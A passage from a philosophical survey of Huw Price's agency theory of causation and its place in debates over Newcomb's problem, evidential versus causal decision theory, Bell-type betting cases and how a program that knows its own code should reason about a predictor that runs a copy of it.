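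Price's main objection was that causal direction can exist where the fork asymmetry doesn't, for example in a world in thermodynamic equilibrium or among microscopic events. Papineau replied that we can imagine causes and effects in such a world but that there couldn't really be any, just as temperature can't exist without molecular motion. Physicists don't readily accept this view for single particles. In Price and Weslake's example of a photon between two polarising filters, physicists find it natural that the photon's state depends on the filter it has passed through and not on the one ahead, even though the fundamental laws are the same in both directions of time.

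Price takes for granted that our choices are usually independent of the past. Papineau's account would explain why they are, but he left the details for later work. His view has since changed. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) argues that probabilistic theories of causation can't satisfactorily explain why the methods for inferring causes from statistics succeed.

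### Interventions without agents

Woodward agrees with Price that the idea of causation developed because people can manipulate some things by manipulating others. But he defines the key notion, an intervention, without mentioning agents. An intervention on A is a "surgical" change to A that can change B only by a route through A. Both human actions and natural events can be interventions.

He has good reason to want this definition, because free acts aren't always surgical. Suppose that 60% of patients recover when a doctor gives them a drug and 40% recover when she gives them nothing. The drug does nothing, and the difference comes entirely from the encouragement of being treated. The doctor acts freely and taking the drug raises the agent probability of recovery, so by the 1993 definition the drug causes recovery. In another of Woodward's examples, an experimenter's choice of which patients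 to treat is unconsciously influenced by how healthy they are. His decisions are voluntary but still correlated with an independent cause of recovery.

Price accepts the point almost entirely. He now says that we take our free acts to reveal causes unless we have reason to think otherwise, and that we learn to correct our mistakes. He compares this to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's story about John, who works in a tie shop and learns to allow for the lighting when judging a tie's colour. Woodward himself suggests that people treat their own voluntary acts as interventions by default, and that this works often enough to be useful.

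The doctor could correct her mistake by giving some patients a dummy pill. If 60% of them recover too, then choosing the drug over the dummy makes no difference, and agent probabilities give the right answer. But people usually try a dummy pill because they suspect that the treatment works by some other route, and that suspicion is already about causes.

Price still denies that interventions are more basic than agency. He asks us to imagine a distant region that we can reach only through two wormholes. Matching clocks, one sent through each, come out running in opposite directions. What we could manipulate in that region, and by what means, would depend on which wormhole we used. He argues that the definition of an intervention can't settle which direction is right unless it draws on our orientation as agents. This is a good argument about the direction of causation, but it doesn't help with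 the doctor's case. Her problem would be the same whichever way time ran, and Woodward's definition gives the right answer to it, while the original agency theory doesn't.

### Particular causes

The theory works best for general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer. Even there, it can fail to identify a cause that has opposing effects. In an example from Papineau, drinking cola makes people put on weight but also makes them exercise more, which exactly cancels the weight gain. Someone who wanted only to gain weight would have no reason to drink cola, so cola doesn't cause weight gain according to the 1993 definition. An agency theorist can reply that cola would be an effective means for someone who kept her exercise constant, but the theorist then has to say what else the agent should hold constant.

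Claims about particular events are harder for the theory to handle. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's stone arrives first and smashes it. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but Billy's stone would have broken it anyway, so someone who knew that Billy was going to throw wouldn't think that Suzy's throw made the bottle any more likely to break. The theorist could look at throws in general, which do make bottles more likely to break, but then Billy's throw would count as a cause too.

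She might do better by following the intermediate steps. Throwing a stone raises the probability that it will hit the bottle, and a hit raises the probability that the bottle will break. Only Suzy's stone hit the bottle, so only her throw was a cause. But this doesn't help when a cause makes its effect less likely. Suppose a golf ball is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it away, and by luck it curves round the green and drops in. The kick was a cause of the hole-in-one, although nobody would choose it as a way to get one.

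A description that included the exact angle and force of the kick might make the hole-in-one likely. The theorist would then need a rule for choosing the right description that didn't depend on already knowing what the kick caused. Similar cases are a problem for many other theories of causation, including those that define a cause as something without which the effect wouldn't have happened. Treating the theory as anthropology doesn't help either, because people do say that the squirrel's kick caused the hole-in-one, and an account of how people talk about causes has to explain why.

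## What became of the view in debates about Newcomb's problem and artificial agents?

Price later defended taking one box in Newcomb's problem, at least against some predictors, although his argument about Coco seems to imply taking both. If a deliberating agent's act gives her no evidence about the act's past, it gives her no evidence about the predictor's guess, and EDT, like CDT, favours taking both boxes.

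His theory of causation left room for this. Price's 2011 paper on supernatural evidence cites the 1991 paper for the view that whenever the evidence really favours one-boxing, causal reasoning, properly understood, favours it too. On his theory, if taking one box is an effective means to finding the million, it also causes the million to be there, but this leaves open whether taking one box is an effective means.

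### Which predictors matter

To find out, Price proposes assigning people at random to take one box or both. Suppose the predictor is a seer who perceives future choices, even those settled by a coin. People assigned to one box will still find the million, so you should take one box. Now suppose the predictor works from your psychology, as a very good human predictor might. It can't foresee a coin toss, so people assigned to one box will find the million no more often than anyone else, and you should take both. The smoking gene falls on the same side, because people assigned not to smoke would have the gene as often as people assigned to smoke. (The test isn't perfect. The predictor in Nozick's original version penalises anyone who chooses at random.)

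So the advice in medical cases and the link between causes and effective means are unchanged since 1991. The random test is a later addition, and it makes Price a two-boxer whenever the predictor is at all realistic.

You are not choosing at random, though, so Price needs a reason to think that the figures for random choices apply to you. If you could discover the predictor's guess before choosing, you could do the opposite. He concludes that while you are deciding, you can't take your choice to be correlated with anything you could in principle find out first. A correlation with something you couldn't find out may remain, and he counts any that does as causal.

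This argument proves less than he needs. A smoker could take a genetic test and act against the result, but if she hasn't taken it, the gene may still be influencing her, just as aching joints could influence the barometer's keeper.

### News from the future

Lewis, a firm two-boxer, held that your confidence in an event should normally match what you think its objective chance is. This is his Principal Principle, and he allowed an exception for information from the future. If a trustworthy crystal ball shows a fair coin landing tails, you should expect tails, even though the chance is still one half. Price argues that this exception is hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

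In his example, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. You get $100 if you bet on heads and win, and $50 if you bet on tails and win. Given the coin's even chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. But Satan, who can see the future and is telling the truth, tells you that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet on it, and half the time when you don't. Based on what he says, a bet on heads is worth about $1 and a bet on tails about $49.50.

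If you have to bet, Lewis can use Satan's 99% probability of tails and choose tails. If you are allowed to decline, that probability is conditional on your betting, but Lewis's formula for causal decision theory uses unconditional probabilities. Price takes the unconditional probability of tails to be one half, which makes heads the better bet. It would be very strange if being allowed to turn down free money changed which side you should bet on.

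Lewis can reply that the bet costs nothing, so you can be almost certain that you will take it, which makes the unconditional probability of tails almost 99% as well. If b is your probability of betting, the probability of heads is 0.01 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b), and CDT favours heads only when b is below about 34%. Price would object that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her own acts, but Lewis needn't agree.

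Another of Price's examples is harder to answer. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take the usual second box, which contains $1,000. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. The payoffs and probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Price thinks that anyone who would trust a crystal ball about a coin should trust Satan and take one box.

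But an ordinary crystal ball tells you how the coin will land, while Satan tells you only how the result correlates with your choice. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that causalists can treat these two kinds of news differently, and that foreknowledge therefore poses no new threat to CDT. Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle has told you that it will land tails. A causalist who went by the 50% chance would value the bet at $25 and take it, even though it is certain to lose. Gallow instead holds fixed everything that your choice doesn't affect, including how the coin lands. The bet is then worth −$50, so you should refuse it.

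Gallow illustrates the other kind of news with a story about two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either present, and the oracle says that the one you put it on will turn out to contain the toy. Putting the sticker on your own present would be good news, but Gallow says it wouldn't get you the toy. If you paid $90 to do it, someone who could see inside the presents would think you were wasting the money.

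Gallow admits that CDT's advice can depend on what you expect yourself to do. Suppose you must flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. The white coin is biased towards tails, and you neither win nor lose money by flipping it. The oracle says that whichever coin you flip will land tails. On Gallow's calculation, flipping the black coin is worth $30 minus $120 times your probability of flipping it, so CDT recommends it only while that probability is below 25%. He regards this as a real defect in CDT, but an old one, since the same thing happens in Death in Damascus without any oracle.

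This is a good answer to the charge that two-boxers can't make sensible use of a crystal ball. It doesn't settle the argument with Price, because Gallow assumes that the sticker doesn't influence which present holds the toy. If the oracle is reliable enough, the sticker and the toy would stay correlated even if you placed the sticker at random, so the sticker would count as a cause by Price's test.

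### Which comes first, causes or rational choice?

*"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) is about that disagreement. It starts from a story Michael Dummett told in 1954. You find that whenever you say "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and you can't discover any ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add that saying "Click!" costs you twopence. The envelope is already sealed, so you save twopence by keeping quiet, whatever is in it, but when you say "Click!" you don't get a bill.

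Dummett thought it would be rational to say "Click!". In 1954 he called the link between the word and the absence of a bill "quasi-causation", because he thought real causes couldn't come after their effects. By 1964 he was willing to call such links causal. If they are, CDT also favours saying "Click!".

A causalist who disagrees has to explain why the link isn't causal, and Price and Liu think that she faces a dilemma. She could rely on a rule that doesn't mention rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. Then she has to explain why a rational person should obey that rule when obeying it means having more bills to pay. Or she could say that a cause is whatever it would be rational to use as a means, which is close to Price's 1991 theory. Then she can't use facts about causes to show that saying "Click!" is irrational, because she has to know what is rational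 before she can say what causes what.

Price and Liu prefer this subjectivist option and use it to reconcile EDT with CDT. In everyday life, they suggest, beliefs about causes are a convenient record of the conditional probabilities that a deliberating agent ought to have, so someone who follows CDT will do what EDT recommends. In odd cases like Newcomb's problem, they think you should take one box, but you can describe the case in two ways. You can call the link between your choice and the million causal, in which case CDT also recommends one box, or you can keep the ordinary use of "cause" and accept that CDT has exceptions.

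They compare this with a disagreement about chance. Lewis and Ned Hall would place the same bets if they had a crystal ball, but Lewis thought the ball gives you a reason to depart from the chances, whereas Hall thought the chances themselves must be unusual if there is such a ball.

A causalist might reply that she cares about what her choice would change, which is reason enough to attend to causes. Price and Liu answer that one-boxers and two-boxers also disagree about what the choice would change. The two-boxer says that a successful one-boxer would have had an extra $1,000 if she had taken both boxes, but the one-boxer can say that in that case the million wouldn't have been there.

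Price and Liu's case is weaker in the step from subjectivism to one-boxing. Someone could agree that causes are whatever it is rational to use as means, but hold that two-boxing is rational and conclude that taking one box doesn't cause the million to be there. Price and Liu say only that the available account of rationality will "presumably" be the evidentialist's. Their main reason is that one-boxers end up with more money, so the reconciliation depends on whether that is a good argument for one-boxing.

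### Do the winnings prove anything?

In their paper on Arntzenius, Ahmed and Price had defended the argument that one-boxing is rational because everyone can see in advance that one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers. The argument implies that causal decision theory commits its followers to an option that they can foresee will do worse.

This fits awkwardly with Price's random test. If the predictor bases its predictions on people's characters, those who choose one box of their own accord still end up richer on average, but the test favours taking both boxes. Price would have to say, as he did about Coco, that the averages come from the wrong population.

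Lewis's reply to the argument was that the game rewards irrational people, each of whom could have had $1,000 more. Price denies that they could have. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, think his denial makes no difference, because the two-boxer never needed her opponent to agree. They imagine someone who rejects superstition, walks under a ladder and immediately falls over. He looks ridiculous, but he hasn't made a mistake. In the same way, one-boxers and two-boxers each look absurd by the other side's standards without being irrational by their own. They think a determined causalist could even bet on heads after hearing from Satan.

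That position is consistent, but it means that no pattern of winnings could count for or against a decision theory, which is hard to accept when the theory is supposed to help people get what they want.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, has a more damaging reply, which is a game in which followers of EDT predictably do worse. A fair coin lands where you can see it and a demon can't. You announce "Up" or "Down", and the demon then tries to guess how the coin landed. It is also extremely good at predicting your plan, meaning what you would announce after heads and what you would announce after tails. Your winnings are:

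| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you say Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, you say Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, you say Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, you say Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, you should say Up. After tails, the payoffs depend on what the demon expected you to say. If it expected Up after tails too, your announcement doesn't help it and it guesses at random, so Up is worth 34 on average and Down 22. If it expected Down, saying Down reveals how the coin landed and gets you 44, while saying Up misleads the demon and gets you 40.

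The demon is almost certainly right about you, so under EDT you compare 34 for Up with 44 for Down, and say Down. You then win 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT in this case amounts to adding each option's two possible results. Up gets 34 + 40 = 74 and Down gets 22 + 44 = 66, so his followers always say Up. The demon can only guess, and Gallow's followers win (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127 on average.

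Ian Wells had already published a case of this kind, in which followers of EDT pay to restrict their own later choices. Ahmed objected that the comparison was unfair, because followers of the two theories started with different beliefs about what they would do later. Weatherson's game avoids this objection because everyone says Up after heads, and everyone who sees tails has the same beliefs about the game.

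Weatherson argues that comparing winnings favours different theories in different games, sometimes for irrelevant reasons. Followers of Gallow's version of CDT do better than followers of EDT in this game but worse in Newcomb's problem. If the prize of 400 were less than 60, EDT would come out ahead in this game too, although that prize doesn't affect what to do after tails, the only place where the two theories disagree. Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false, and other versions of CDT agree with EDT about this game.

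A defender of EDT can point out that she loses money only because she decides after seeing the coin. If she had to choose a plan before the toss, EDT would recommend saying Up whatever happened. But that doesn't rescue the argument for one-boxing, because Price and Liu decide disputed cases by asking who gets rich, and in this game the person who follows EDT does not.

### A version from quantum physics

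People often dismiss Newcomb's problem because no such predictor exists. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, argues that experiments on entangled particles can raise the same issue. When two particles are entangled, the results of measuring them are linked even if they are far apart. Let A and B be your choices of what to measure on each particle, and a and b the results. If neither measurement affects the other, CDT gives the results the probability

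Σ P(K) × P(a|A & K) × P(b|B & K)

where each K describes everything relevant that your choices don't affect. This has the same form as the theories that the physicist John Bell showed to be incompatible with the predictions of quantum mechanics.

CDT and EDT recommend different bets in a standard game from physics. Each of two particles can be measured in two ways, so there are four combinations of measurements. In three of them you win if the results match, and in the fourth you win if they differ. Whatever K is, it can guarantee a win in at most three of the four combinations. So the causal probabilities of winning average at most 75%, and at least one of them is 75% or lower. Quantum mechanics predicts about 85% for every combination. Suppose that, for the combination with the low causal probability, a ticket costs 80 cents and pays $1 if you win. Under CDT you should refuse it, even after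 watching such tickets win 85% of the time, whereas under EDT you should buy it.

A causalist can avoid the argument's conclusion by accepting that one measurement influences the other, since the formula then no longer applies. Cavalcanti allows for this, and concludes that either CDT is wrong or the bets a rational person should make depend on which causal account of quantum mechanics is true. This is uncomfortable for causalists because physicists who disagree about the causal account can make exactly the same predictions.

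### From agents in general to artificial ones

The 1991 paper has also had readers outside philosophy. The statistician Dawid (2020) cites it in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, along with work by Hans Reichenbach, Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, for the "agency" interpretation of causation, on which a cause is something that someone could manipulate from outside. Dawid asks how data about other people can help you make your own decision.

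He treats an action as something you choose, so he doesn't give it a probability. He gives probabilities only to outcomes, with one set of probabilities for each action you might take, and you pick the action whose outcomes you like best. To use data in this way, you have to know whether an outcome is as probable when you bring about its supposed cause as when that cause arises by itself. With T for the supposed cause, Y for the outcome and F for how T came about, he writes this condition as

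Y ⊥ F | T

which means that once you know T, learning F tells you nothing more about Y. The barometer fails this test, because a storm is far likelier when the mercury falls by itself than when you pump it down.

So Dawid shares Price's starting point but not his larger ambition. He treats manipulation as an undefined basic idea and doesn't try to build causation out of ordinary conditional probabilities. He also doesn't assume that a free choice is automatically independent of the past. Anyone who uses his condition has to justify it for the case at hand, which he warns will often be difficult.

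Dawid's paper is about statistics, not artificial agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and its successor, functional decision theory, are about artificial agents and address Newcomb's problem, but working on the same problem as Price isn't evidence that either theory draws on his work.

Price's view still connects with work on artificial agents over whether a program that knows its own code can regard its choice as free of prior causes. Suppose such a program faces Newcomb's problem, and the predictor made its guess by running an exact copy of the program on the same input. The program can't look up its choice in advance, because running its own code to find out would be making the choice. Price relies here on an argument by the philosopher Jenann Ismael that applies to any system that represents its own activity, human or not. But the program knows that its copy has already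 done whatever it is about to do, so it can be ignorant of its choice without thinking that the choice is independent of the past.

Price's two ways of handling Newcomb's problem give different answers for a program with a copy. The correlation with the copy survives however long the program deliberates, so Price should count the copy's output as an effect of the choice and recommend taking one box. But if a coin toss outside the program settled the choice, the copy's earlier output would no longer be correlated with it, so by his random test the program should take both boxes. This case contradicts his assumption that any correlation that survives deliberation would also survive random choice, which he made on the grounds that following a coin is just one way of choosing.
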